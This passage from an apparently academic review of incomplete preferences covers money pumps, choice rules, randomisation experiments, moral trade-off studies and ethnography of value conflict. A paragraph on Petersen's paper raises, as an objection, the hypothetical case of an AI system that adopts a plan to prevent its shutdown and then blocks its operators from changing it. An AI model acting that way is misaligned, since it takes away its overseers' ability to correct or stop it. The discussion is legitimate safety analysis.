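| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but don't rank anchovy against either. If they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and then the anchovy for pepperoni, John vetoes the first swap. They are left with mushroom even though both prefer pepperoni. One person with two values could lose out in the same way.

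Wentworth and Lorell think the friends should make a contract. John promises not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they start with anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. On average, their possible plans have these results:

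| Plan | What they eat | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | Half mushroom, half anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both swaps | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | Always anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

With the contract, they accept both swaps, and each does better than if they had refused both. They eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces all the mushroom.

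If offers of pepperoni came three times as often as offers of anchovy, the contract would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. The friends could then agree that David's promise binds only one time in three, chosen at random. This would raise David's average to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5, again without changing the amount of anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with such gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them, since doing so can leave them better off even by their original preferences.

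They admit that the friends in their example, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. If the friends thought ahead throughout, they could compare whole plans and discard refusing both swaps, the one plan that is worse for both of them. They could choose any of the other three, so they wouldn't need to settle in advance how much John's tastes count against David's. Thornley proposes a general rule along these lines, the Caprice Rule, under which you discard any series of trades if another available series is at least as good by all your values and better by at least one, and choose freely among the rest.

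Wentworth objected that people seldom know which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can treat uncertain offers as lotteries, as in the table for the pizzas. This works if the agent has some idea of the probabilities. An agent with no idea which offers are coming can still miss an improvement, but so can an agent with complete preferences, such as someone who turns down a job just before the employer doubles the salary.

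### Strong Maximality

People with incomplete preferences also need a rule for choosing among options. The usual candidate is Maximality, which permits any option if nothing available is strictly preferred to it. Bradley (2015) argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that Maximality permits too much when someone is indifferent between some options and leaves others unranked.

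His example is a teacher who knows her students' abilities only roughly:

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better in a subject only if their score ranges don't overlap. She ranks Ann above Bob, because Ann is better at maths and their English scores overlap. She ranks Bob and Carol level, because each is better in one subject. She doesn't rank Ann against Carol, because their ranges overlap in both subjects. This violates transitivity, which would put Ann above Carol. Bradley doesn't think the teacher is irrational, given how little she can tell about Ann and Carol.

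If the teacher has one prize to award, Maximality permits her to give it to Ann or Carol. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, permits only Ann. Under this rule, the teacher first eliminates Bob, because she ranks Ann above him. She then eliminates Carol, because she ranks Carol level with Bob, whom she has already eliminated.

Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference, even if some of the other links are indifferences. This condition, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, is weaker than transitivity when preferences are incomplete. Bradley adds that preferences that meet it are not vulnerable to money pumps.

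That is true only of pumps that force a loss. Each of Mei's values ranks all her options, so her preferences under the unanimity rule are transitive and the two rules are equivalent for her. H, K and R are all permissible in a single choice. After the briefing, R and H− are both permissible, so Strong Maximality alone doesn't stop her from paying £200 for nothing.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) adds the missing protection with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers the plans that are permissible now and picks one that wasn't strictly worse than another such plan at an earlier point. After the briefing, Strong Maximality permits both R and H−, but H− was worse than H when Mei still had her free leave, so she takes R.

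Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never even accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. He proves several results about agents whose preferences meet Suzumura's condition:

- An agent who uses Strong Maximality without any foresight is unexploitable when there is no uncertainty.
- An agent who looks ahead and uses Dynamic Strong Maximality is also opportunistic. This remains true under uncertainty if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
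- If the agent uses a suitable form of backward induction with this rule, even that restriction is unnecessary.

These theorems are compatible with the Precaution Money Pump because Petersen's agent takes past options into account and so doesn't accept separability. The theorems show that such a policy is consistent and protects the agent in a very wide range of cases, but they can't show that separability is false.

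### Do the gaps disappear?

Each time Mei turns something down, Petersen's rule limits what she may do later, so she may end up acting as if her preferences were complete. This already happens in the pizza example, where each of the three remaining plans is one that someone with a complete ranking could follow. In the AI debate, the worry is that a system designed to have incomplete preferences could lose the benefits of having them.

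Petersen replies that what an agent is free to do differs from what it actually does. Suppose a mule cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water and arbitrarily sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will eat the hay, but it hasn't acquired a preference for hay, because it was equally free to go to the water.

This answer assumes that the agent knew which options it might face. Past refusals can have more effect if new options turn up unexpectedly. Suppose Mei takes the relief post (R) instead of H, and the clinic then unexpectedly offers her leave for a £200 fee (H−). She must refuse H− because she has already turned down H, and an observer might think she prefers R to H−. Petersen proves that such effects are limited. Gaps in the agent's preferences close only if new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete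 those preferences can become in practice.

A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects that, for AI safety, a system's behaviour matters more than which plans were permissible at the start. A system might arbitrarily adopt a plan to keep its shutdown button from being pressed, and then actively stop its operators from changing that plan. It would not help the operators that the opposite plan had also been permissible.

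The objection is weaker when a person is asking whether her own outlook is coherent. Once Mei has committed to going abroad, her colleagues may find her as predictable as someone with complete preferences. But she can still truthfully tell them that she had good reason to stay with her father and that she doesn't think the relief post was better.

### Gaps and coin tosses

Preferential gaps cause a different kind of trouble when chance is involved. Suppose Mei decides to let a fair coin choose between H and R, and can pick one of two deals:

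| Deal | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | H | R |
| Sweetened | R+ | H+ |

R+ is the relief post plus a weekly call to her father, which raises the score for filial duty from 0 to 1. H+ is nursing her father plus giving £100 to relief work, which raises the score for total benefit from 4 to 5.

The sweetened deal seems better, since it gives Mei the same chances of improved outcomes. It also stochastically dominates the plain deal, which means that for every possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give her something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. But whichever way the coin lands, she won't prefer what the sweetened deal gives her to what the plain deal would have given her. If it lands heads, she gets R+ instead of H, and if it lands tails, she gets H+ instead of R. She has a gap between the two outcomes in each case. The philosopher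 Caspar Hare described this kind of case, now known as opaque sweetening, in 2010.

Under what Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, calls the Never Worse Principle, you shouldn't rank one option below another if it never does worse. Someone could use this principle to argue that Mei doesn't have to prefer the sweetened deal. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps in their preferences must violate transitivity if it includes the principle. He thinks the resulting money pump is more serious than the one used to argue for completeness.

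The conflict appears when we compare both deals with a third, which gives Mei R on heads and H on tails. The sweetened deal is better than the third whichever way the coin lands. The third deal is as good as the plain one, because it only swaps the outcomes for heads and tails. By transitivity, the sweetened deal is then better than the plain one, which contradicts the Never Worse Principle.

A stronger version of the principle leads directly to a circle. Suppose Mei prefers one gamble to another whenever it gives her something better in at least one case and never gives her anything worse. Francis and Gustafsson consider three gambles like these, with three equally likely cases:

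| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | H+ | R | H |
| G2 | H | H+ | R |
| G3 | R | H | H+ |

G1 gives her a better outcome than G2 in case 1, and she has gaps between their outcomes in the other two cases. So she prefers G1 to G2, and for similar reasons G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. The Upfront Money Pump then works on her, although her preferences among H, H+ and R themselves are not circular.

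Defenders of the Never Worse Principle can argue that Mei would have no preference for the sweetened deal once she had seen the coin, so perhaps she doesn't need one beforehand. Francis and Gustafsson answer with a simpler case. If one ticket pays you £1 on heads and another pays £1 on tails, you should be indifferent between them now, even though you can be certain you won't be after the toss. So it isn't always right to adopt an attitude in advance just because you know you will have it later.

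Their argument for the sweetened deal depends on Mei being indifferent to a swap of heads and tails. They support this by comparing H and R with an outcome that is no better than either of them by any value. Let Z be losing her job over a lie that helps nobody, while her father goes without care, which scores 0 on all three values. Mei should be indifferent between H on heads with Z on tails and the reverse, since nothing in that choice is hard to compare. The same goes for R and Z. Now consider these gambles, again with three equally likely cases:

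| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | R | Z |
| 2 | Z | R | H |
| 3 | R | Z | H |
| 4 | R | H | Z |

Each gamble is the same as the one above it, except that Z has swapped places with either H or R. Mei should therefore be indifferent between neighbouring gambles and, by transitivity, between the top and bottom ones, which differ only in that H and R have swapped places. If she may ignore the case in which both gambles give the same outcome, she should also be indifferent to swapping H and R on a coin toss.

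This assumes the sure-thing principle, that people should ignore cases in which two gambles have the same outcome. Not everyone accepts it, but Mei can reach the same conclusion from her scores. On average, the plain deal scores 5 for filial duty, 2 for honesty and 7 for total benefit, and the sweetened deal scores 5.5, 2 and 7.5. If she applies the unanimity rule to these averages, she should prefer the sweetened deal, because it is better by two values and equal by the third.

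*Ensemble Prospectism* (Kaivanto 2016) develops another way to choose between such gambles. It refines Hare's rule, prospectism, which permits a gamble if it comes out best on at least one consistent way of filling the gaps in the agent's preferences. Martin Peterson had found a weak money pump against Hare's rule, and the refined rule avoids it.

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, use risk to argue against many kinds of incompleteness. One of their principles is that a lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The other is that a lottery is better if it gives some people clearly better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. If they are right, a moral outlook that leaves some options unranked may be mistaken even if nobody can exploit the person who holds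 it.

Francis and Gustafsson reject a similar principle about preferences. They compare a job offering $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to an even chance of two other jobs, one offering $100,000 and 55 days and the other $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, so someone who values both money and holidays in proportion to their amount should prefer the first job. But they may have no preference between the first job and either of the other two. Mei's preference for resigning openly over a lottery between H, K and R has the same structure.

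## How value conflict shows up in choices

Mei can say that she has a preferential gap between nursing her father and going abroad. Someone who only watched her would have to infer it, and most of what people do when they feel torn can also be explained more simply. They may be indifferent, or they may clearly prefer one option and sometimes choose the other by mistake.

### Five signs of conflict

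If a person's values conflict, we might expect one or more of these signs:

| Sign | Could it be indifference? | Could it be error? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing differently when the same question comes up again | Yes | Yes |
| Taking a long time, or putting the choice off | Unlikely, since either option will do | Yes, if the options are hard to judge |
| Paying to toss a coin or to avoid choosing | No | Only if paying is itself a mistake |
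| Ignoring a small improvement to one option | No | Yes, if the person overlooks it |
| Refusing to trade one value for another at any price | No | Unlikely |

Reversals are the easiest sign of conflict to observe and the least informative. A shopper who is indifferent between two identical cartons of milk may take the left one today and the right one tomorrow. Ignoring a small improvement rules out indifference, as it did with the apple and the orange, but the shopper may have missed the new price. Paying for a coin toss is harder to explain by indifference or carelessness. Refusing to trade is also a doubtful sign, because someone who ranks promises above everything else will refuse without feeling torn.

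### Asking the same question three times

Since the 1950s, experiments have shown that people who face the same pair of lotteries twice often choose differently the second time. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people do this on purpose. The researchers gave 80 students ten pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected choice. In the first part, each pair came up several times, with other pairs in between. In a later part, the students chose from seven of the pairs three times in a row, knowing in advance that they would.

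Some pairs were easy, such as 98 tokens for certain or 103 for certain. In the hard pairs, each lottery was better in some way. For example, one offered a 75% chance of 38 tokens and a 25% chance of 77, while the other offered equal chances of 16 or 94.

Ninety per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did so when the repetitions came in a row. Almost all the reversals were on hard pairs. Students answering the same question again within seconds can't have forgotten their previous answer, and their mood is unlikely to have changed. In a questionnaire afterwards, most of the students who had switched said they had done so deliberately, often to spread their risk.

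Indifference is also a poor explanation. In three of the four hard pairs, the options differed more in average payoff than in the pair with 98 and 103 tokens, on which hardly anyone wavered. Students could also pay one token, worth five cents, to let a computer toss a coin for them. An indifferent student would have kept the token, but 29 per cent of students paid at least once.

But deliberate randomising doesn't show that a person's preferences have gaps. Mei might set honesty aside and judge every option, including lotteries, by the lower of its average scores for filial duty and total benefit. Nursing her father (H) would then get 4 and the relief post (R) would get 0. A fair coin toss between them averages 5 for filial duty and 7 for total benefit, so it would get 5. Mei would pay a little for the coin toss, although she ranks all three options without a gap. She violates the independence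 axiom, because she ranks a mixture of two options above both. Agranov and Ortoleva explain their results with a model of this kind, in which a cautious agent has several utility functions and uses the most pessimistic one.

*Why Is Choice Stochastic?* contrasts deliberate randomisation with a rival explanation, that people choose less consistently when they prefer one option only weakly. Differences in expected utility predicted few of the reversals in the students' answers, which counts against the rival explanation. But Agranov and Ortoleva estimated each student's utilities from a single investment task, which may be a poor guide to how strongly that student preferred one lottery to another.

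### How wide the undecided range can be

Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) review later experiments in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, including one of their own that bears on small improvements. People compared a sure amount of money with an even chance of $20 or nothing, and could set the probability of getting each option. On average, they wanted to randomise for every sure amount between $5.30 and $12. That range is far too wide to be explained by indifference or by people overlooking a few pennies.

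Another experiment in the review is closer to a moral conflict. Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher let people keep €7.50 and leave another person with nothing, split the money so that both got €5, or toss a coin to decide between the two. About a third chose the coin toss. When the options were money or a mug for themselves, only 6 per cent did. This might mean that a conflict between self-interest and fairness leaves people more undecided than a choice between two possessions. But a coin toss is also a recognised way of being fair, because it gives the other person a chance, so some people may have preferred it to either option.

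People randomise outside the laboratory too. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, and only one, chosen at random, would count. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker found that 14 per cent submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no strategic reason to.

A person who declines to let a coin decide may still be torn between the options. Early results suggest that people who like to randomise over gains dislike randomising over losses, and many moral dilemmas are choices between losses. Wording also matters. When Permana labelled the random option "I am not sure what to choose", people chose it less than 10 per cent of the time.

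### Letting people say they don't know

A more direct method is to let people report that they can't rank two options. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) did this in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* with gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $11 if it was and $9 if it wasn't, while another paid $2 if it was and $14 if it wasn't. The 639 main participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two equally, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

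To give people a reason to answer honestly, Nielsen and Rigotti had a computer program use each person's rankings to predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, then pay out that gamble. The program ignored "don't know" answers, so nobody gained by inventing a ranking. If a coin had been tossed after each "don't know", people who liked randomising would have given that answer just to get the coin toss.

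In this simple setting, 39 per cent of participants reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3 per cent of all answers. People didn't confuse gaps with indifference, since almost everyone ranked the two options the same when comparing a gamble with itself. They tended to report gaps between gambles with very different payoffs, and took longest over those answers. Another group faced more complicated and ambiguous gambles and reported gaps much more often, and 76 per cent of them reported at least one.

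Participants also made the same comparisons without being able to answer "indifferent" or "don't know". Transitivity violations were far more common in this part, and Nielsen and Rigotti traced about a third of them to pairs that people had called equal or been unable to rank. This is a problem for anyone looking for Condorcet cycles in one person's choices, as May did with marriage partners, because if people have to guess about pairs they can't rank, some of the guesses will form cycles even if their preferences don't.

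Nielsen and Rigotti also counted cases in which someone strictly preferred one gamble in the first format and the other gamble in the second. They found at least one such reversal in 95 per cent of participants and interpret these reversals as a sign of gaps people didn't report. But occasional mistakes could produce a figure that high. Someone who slipped independently on 6 per cent of 50 comparisons would have about a 95 per cent chance of at least one reversal. Their better evidence is that reversals were most common on the pairs that other participants said they couldn't rank, though hard pairs may produce more mistakes as well as more gaps.

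The gaps didn't come mainly from uncertainty about the facts. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36 per cent reported a gap, compared with 43 per cent of those who weren't. When Nielsen and Rigotti told another group the exact probability, just as many reported gaps. Like Mei, these people knew the facts but not how much risk they wanted to take.

Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, studied choices between a gamble with known odds, a gamble with unknown odds, and an even chance of getting either gamble. About half of their participants made choices that don't fit models assuming both completeness and certainty independence, the principle that mixing two options with the same sure payment shouldn't change which is better. The pattern alone doesn't show which assumption failed, but according to Tilburg University's abstract of the paper,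 about half the participants behaved as a particular model of incomplete preferences predicts, and mistakes can't explain the pattern.

### Do moral trade-offs pass a consistency test?

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) studied a conflict between moral values by asking 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing the enemy's civilians would bring a quicker surrender and save soldiers on both sides. In every version of the scenario, the country could minimise total deaths only by killing the most civilians. Most versions also allowed a compromise between sparing civilians and saving soldiers.

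Guzmán and colleagues checked the answers against the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Roughly, GARP forbids a series of choices from implying both that one option is better than another and that it isn't. Take two versions of the dilemma, with the numbers of lives in millions:

| Version | Spare all civilians | An intermediate option | Save all soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 civilians, 0 soldiers | 1 civilian, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 7 soldiers |
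| 2 | 4 civilians, 0 soldiers | 2 civilians, 3 soldiers | 0 civilians, 6 soldiers |

Suppose someone spares all the civilians in version 1 and saves all the soldiers in version 2. The first choice implies that sparing 2 million civilians is better than saving 7 million soldiers, and therefore better than saving 6 million. The second implies that saving 6 million soldiers is better than saving 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians, and therefore better than sparing only the 2 million civilians. These judgements contradict each other, although the person never had to choose directly between 2 million civilians and 6 million soldiers.

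Each participant answered 21 versions under one description of the war and the same 21 under another. Under the basic description, in which the civilians had opposed the war and the army had drafted the soldiers, 71 per cent never violated GARP. When Guzmán and colleagues simulated people who answered at random, the simulated people had a median of 61 violations, and almost none had zero. Of the real participants who chose at least one compromise, 59 per cent had no violations.

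The other descriptions changed the weight people gave to each group. People protected civilians more when the soldiers had volunteered, and less when the civilians had supported the war. 78 per cent of participants judged differently under their two descriptions, but most stayed consistent within each one. This breaks no axiom, because killing a volunteer and killing a conscript can reasonably be treated as different outcomes.

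People can consistently combine a rule against killing bystanders with a concern for the number of lives saved. Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system that weighs moral values and picks the option that is most right. They present this as evidence against Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which emotion forbids harming people and reasoning counts lives. On their reading, the theory rules out compromise between the two. Greene replied that the theory doesn't deny that people can compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues, 2023), the team answered that the theory still can't explain why the compromises were so consistent.

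Their argument that only weighing could produce such compromises seems too strong. Suppose a participant followed a simple rule of always sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers. If every point between the two extremes were available, this rule would never violate GARP, because the same choices would maximise the product of the two numbers. Participants can't all have used this rule, since on average they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But passing the GARP test doesn't prove that someone weighed anything, because anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically. In all, 367 participants did one or the other throughout.

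The dilemma was also easier than Mei's because both of its values concern numbers of lives, which gave participants a common unit even if they didn't count every life equally. They couldn't answer that they didn't know, either. Someone with a gap might have settled on a compromise early and stuck to it, which would produce the same results.

### Prices people won't name

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied choices in which people object to weighing one value against another. He distinguished taboo trade-offs, between a sacred value such as a life and an ordinary one such as money, from tragic trade-offs, between two sacred values. In a 2000 study, Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator who could pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought less of the administrator if he took a long time to decide,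 even if he saved the boy. When he had to choose between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

Delay is an imperfect sign of conflict, because someone can answer quickly and still feel conflicted. If Mei's aunt asked her whether she would leave her father for a higher salary, Mei might say no at once because hesitating would look shameful, and then lie awake thinking about the money.

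According to *Robots in the moral loop*, people resist making taboo trade-offs explicitly but may make them anyway. A son who says that no sum could matter more than his mother's health may still choose the cheaper of two care homes. His choice suggests that he gives her health a large but finite weight, rather than the absolute priority his words imply.

*Safe by Design Regulation for Academic Experimentation and Value Conflicts*, which discusses how engineers can handle conflicting values, describes a middle position. On this view, a moral obligation sets a minimum for each value, and people may trade one value for another only above those minimums. Mei might skip an evening with her father to raise money for relief work, but refuse to leave him without care however much good it would do. She would look like someone who weighs her values if we offered her only small trades, and like an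 absolutist if we offered only drastic ones.

### Several rankings in one person

An experimenter who sees only which of two options a person picks can't tell a hard choice from a trivial one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, offer a model that distinguishes the two. They study how designers find out what people want from automated decisions, such as which patient should get a kidney. In their model, a person has several weighted priorities, each of which ranks the options completely and transitively.

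For any two options, we add up the weighted advantages of the first over the second, and separately those of the second over the first. The model then uses two numbers. The sum of the two totals shows how much is at stake, and the difference shows how clearly one option is ahead. This gives four possible states:

- If the sum is below a threshold, the person is indifferent.
- If the sum is high enough and the difference is a large enough share of it, the person prefers whichever option is ahead, which accounts for two of the states.
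- If the sum is high enough but the difference is too small a share of it, the person is in conflict.

Flanigan and Si call these states latent because they may differ from the person's answers. Here is how the model applies to Mei, if we divide her scores by ten and set both thresholds at 0.25. H+ is, as before, H plus a £100 gift to relief work. The weights are for filial duty, honesty and total benefit, in that order:

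| Comparison | For the first | For the second | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| H or R, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | Conflict |
| H+ or R, equal weights | 0.33 | 0.30 | Conflict |
| H or R, weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | Prefers H |
| Two equally good buses to her father's house | 0 | 0 | Indifference |

In the second row, the improvement puts H+ slightly ahead, but not by enough to end the conflict. The model therefore predicts insensitivity to small improvements even for someone with exact weights. It differs from the unanimity rule because a strong enough majority of the weighted evidence can end the conflict. Like a weighted sum, it never produces circular strict preferences.

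Most standard methods for learning preferences from pairwise choices use only the difference between the options' totals. They would give each option a 50% chance both in Mei's choice between H and R and in her choice between the buses. If she has to pick one option, her answer doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Values that concern a whole plan

Forced comparisons can also hide a value completely. Suppose you have two equally useful books to give away, and your cousin and a neighbour each want both. You care mostly about equality and slightly about family. If we ask who should get the first book, choosing your cousin is more equal if your neighbour gets the second, but less equal if your cousin gets that one too. These possibilities cancel out, so you choose your cousin because of family, and you do the same when we ask about the second book. Anyone who followed your two answers would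 give both books to your cousin, which is nearly the worst outcome by your own values.

Flanigan and Si prove that in such cases no amount of data from separate comparisons can reveal how much equality matters to the person, who would give the same answers at any weight from zero to just below one. They add that such values can even make someone's pairwise choices look circular.

Suppose Mei values dividing the coming year between her father and relief work. If we ask whether she should spend the first six months at home or abroad, she can't answer until she knows where she will spend the second six. It would be better to ask her to compare plans for the whole year.

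### Simulated people and real ones

Flanigan and Si tested how much harm forced answers do by simulating 40 people, each with random weights on five features of imaginary candidates for some benefit. A program estimated each person's weights from forced choices. Simulated people who were conflicted or indifferent tossed a coin, went by their most important decisive feature, or picked the candidate most like themselves.

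The program's estimates of the weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, depending on the simulated people's habit. But decisions based on those estimates lost at most 2.6 per cent of the available value on average. The worst single loss ranged from 17 per cent for people who went by their top feature to 39 per cent for people who favoured candidates like themselves. So a program can predict most of someone's choices well and still be wrong about what matters to them.

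In a second set of simulations, people could report that they were undecided, which usually made the program's estimates much more accurate. With moderately high thresholds, the program estimated the weights almost exactly after about 25 questions. After 100 questions, its error was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced choices under ideal conditions. When it threw out the questions people couldn't answer, the error was 0.34. Reported indecision is informative because it means that the weighted evidence on each side is close, or that there is little of it. Surprisingly, it made almost no difference whether people said which of these was the reason.

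These simulated people reported their states accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si point out that real people might say they are undecided just to save effort. We would then have another reason to distinguish conflict from indifference, because we would need to know whether the person would mind being overruled.

Their evidence from real people comes from studies of decisions about who should receive a kidney. In research they cite by Boerstler, Keswani and their colleagues, people found such comparisons difficult, gave unstable answers, or had little confidence in their answers. In experiments by McElfresh and colleagues, participants often said they were undecided when given that option.

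Flanigan and Si also went back to 20 of Keswani and colleagues' interviews, in which each person talked through three choices between patients. One choice was between a patient who had a dependent and would live ten more years and a patient who had no dependents and would live twenty. One participant thought about what ten years would mean to a child and said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision such as hedging, self-correction and going back and forth. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and 8 people showed them in at least two of their three choices.

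People often hedge when they think aloud, so some of these signs may mean very little. The remark about sleep is better evidence of conflict, because people rarely lose sleep over trivial choices. The lost sleep also resembles the moral residue that Williams described, except that this participant was anticipating it.

### From choices back to values

Suppose Mei hands in the certificate and goes home to her father. She may have judged this best, or she may have had no preference and gone home because she had to do something. To find out, we could ask her to choose again with a slightly better relief post, and let her say that she doesn't know. If she changes her answer from day to day, ignores the improvement and says she can't rank the options, conflict is the best explanation. If she goes home every time, we still can't tell whether she prefers it or is sticking to an arbitrary decision,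 as she would under the policies that protect people from money pumps.

A consistent series of choices doesn't reveal how many values an agent has, and neither does a single ranking. An inconsistent series doesn't show that she has several, because someone with only one value can make mistakes about how to promote it.

We learn more if we change a fact that matters to one value and not to the others, as Guzmán and colleagues did when they turned conscripts into volunteers. We could ask Mei what she would do if a hired nurse would look after her father just as well, or if he had abandoned her as a child. Each change would remove some of her possible reasons for filial duty but not others.

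These are hypothetical questions, and people don't always do what they predict. Mei can't try out a different childhood, so for some of her values we have only her answers and the reasons she gives.

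## Ambivalence, integrity and the unity of a person

Experiments on choice reveal little about what it is like to live by a value that another of one's values condemns. Even if Mei's preferences were perfectly orderly, she might not recognise herself in what she had done. Anthropologists are better placed to study this division because they may live among people for years and hear them explain their actions.

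### The Urapmin

About 390 Urapmin live in West Sepik Province, Papua New Guinea. Joel Robbins recounts in *Becoming Sinners* (2004) that no Western missionaries settled among them, but that from the 1960s they sent young men to study with Baptists in neighbouring communities. A Christian revival reached them in 1977, and within about a year everyone had converted. Howell reports in *Conviction of Sin, Hope for Redemption* that they destroyed their ancestors' bones.

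When Robbins arrived in 1991, the Urapmin considered themselves entirely Christian. But they still gardened, hunted and married in the old way, and judged each other by the standards that went with it. Robbins (2007), in *Between Reproduction and Freedom*, calls the older value "relationalism", because it counts acts as good when they create or strengthen relationships. A good person keeps up existing ties, which the Urapmin call acting lawfully, and has enough will to start new ones, for example by pushing someone to make a garden together. The Urapmin see people with too much will as pushy and people with too little as weak.

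Urapmin Christianity is about the individual, since God will judge people one at a time. Anger and strong desire are sins in themselves, and so is imposing one's will on anyone. The same act can therefore look very different by the two standards:

| Act | By the older standard | By the Christian standard |
|---|---|---|
| Giving a gift to someone new | Good, if the giver doesn't neglect existing ties | Sinful, because it is willful |
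| Hunting with one's father-in-law | Good, because it honours an existing tie | Suspect, because a brother left behind may be angry |
| Staying out of marriage negotiations | Selfish | Good, because it keeps the heart peaceful |

Nobody in any possible world could start new relationships by force of will and also never be willful, so these rules fail Marcus's test.

The Urapmin deal with the conflict mainly through ritual. They confess their sins in detail to a pastor or deacon and then join a group dance called a Spirit disko. The Holy Spirit possesses the dancers and fights to throw the sins out of their bodies, until the dancers collapse on the church floor. They start again free of those sins, but they go back to the same gardens and relatives.

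This way of life is hard on them. They believe that Jesus may return at any moment, and they watch themselves even on the way to their gardens, in case they covet the crops they pass. People who try to stay out of trouble by limiting their relationships risk being seen by their neighbours as almost "rubbish", meaning people without ties.

Robbins traces this anxiety to the lack of a ranking between values. In many societies one value takes priority, and lesser values have their own settings in which people can follow them without much thought. The Urapmin have two values that each apply to the whole of life, so they constantly have to choose between them. Robbins points out that many other Protestants hold equally strict beliefs and still treat large parts of life, such as work, as routine. This comparison supports his explanation but is not decisive, since those Protestants differ from the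 Urapmin in many other ways. The anxiety might also have another cause, because a religion that forbids feeling angry might torment people in a village where every gift disappoints someone, even if they had no other values.

Debra McDougall, in *Christianity, Relationality and the Material Limits of Individualism* (2009), puts more weight on how the Urapmin make their living. They farm land that belongs to groups of kin, and McDougall argues that as long as they do, they can't become individualists just by wanting to. Robbins also mentions the unchanged economy, so the two differ mostly in emphasis. But the difference matters for what could end the conflict, because reflection can't free an Urapmin family from depending on its relatives for food.

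In *The Productive Potential of Moral Failure in Lived Islam and Christianity*, Kloos and Beekers discuss both the Urapmin and the Egyptian research below. They argue that a sense of failure is often part of how believers form their faith, since people who feel they have fallen short may try harder. On this reading, Urapmin who confess and dance are practising their religion rather than recovering from a breakdown in it.

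The Urapmin also show why orderly preferences don't guarantee an undivided person. Imagine an Urapmin man who always gives the gift, always confesses afterwards, and would make the same choice whatever reasonable sacrifice it required. A utility function could represent his choices, but he would still believe, each time, that he had sinned by giving and that he would have been selfish if he hadn't.

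### Young Egyptians and Ramadan

According to Landorf's (2019) review of Samuli Schielke's book *Egypt in the Future Tense*, Schielke followed the lives of young Egyptians, mostly men, from a village in the Nile Delta between 2006 and 2013. They wanted to be good Muslims, but they also wanted love, money, fun and a way out of boredom.

In *Being good in Ramadan* (2009), Schielke argued that anthropologists had written too much about consistently pious Muslims and too little about the majority, who are pious only some of the time. During Ramadan, the young men in the village he studied fasted and prayed, but also played football and enjoyed the festive nights. After the feast that ends the month, some of them went back to smoking hashish, watching pornography and harassing women in parks. Schielke thought that the strictness of Ramadan made laxity easier for the rest of the year, because people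 who believe that God forgives the past year's sins during Ramadan have less reason to avoid sinning in the other eleven months.

Fadil and Fernando (2015) object that Schielke hardly says how the young men themselves explained the difference. Someone who watches pornography may still think it wrong, in which case he is failing by his own standard rather than holding a second one. Their main example is Mustafa, a former Salafi (a follower of a strict revivalist form of Islam) who had started smoking again, prayed irregularly and kept up friendships with women. Schielke had described him as moving from commitment to ambivalence, but Fadil and Fernando say that Mustafa saw his laxity as temporary and hoped to return to a stricter life.

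Schielke (2015), in *Living with unresolved differences*, replied that both sides had been wrong about Mustafa. By 2010 Mustafa was working as a sales representative. He told Schielke that prayer and giving alms had taken root in his character, but that his life only approximated these values. He drew a straight line on the table with his finger, then a second line that followed it but curved off to the left and right. He said he had been "a much better person back then", but also more naive, and that one must sometimes be tough and exploit the situation to get along in the world.

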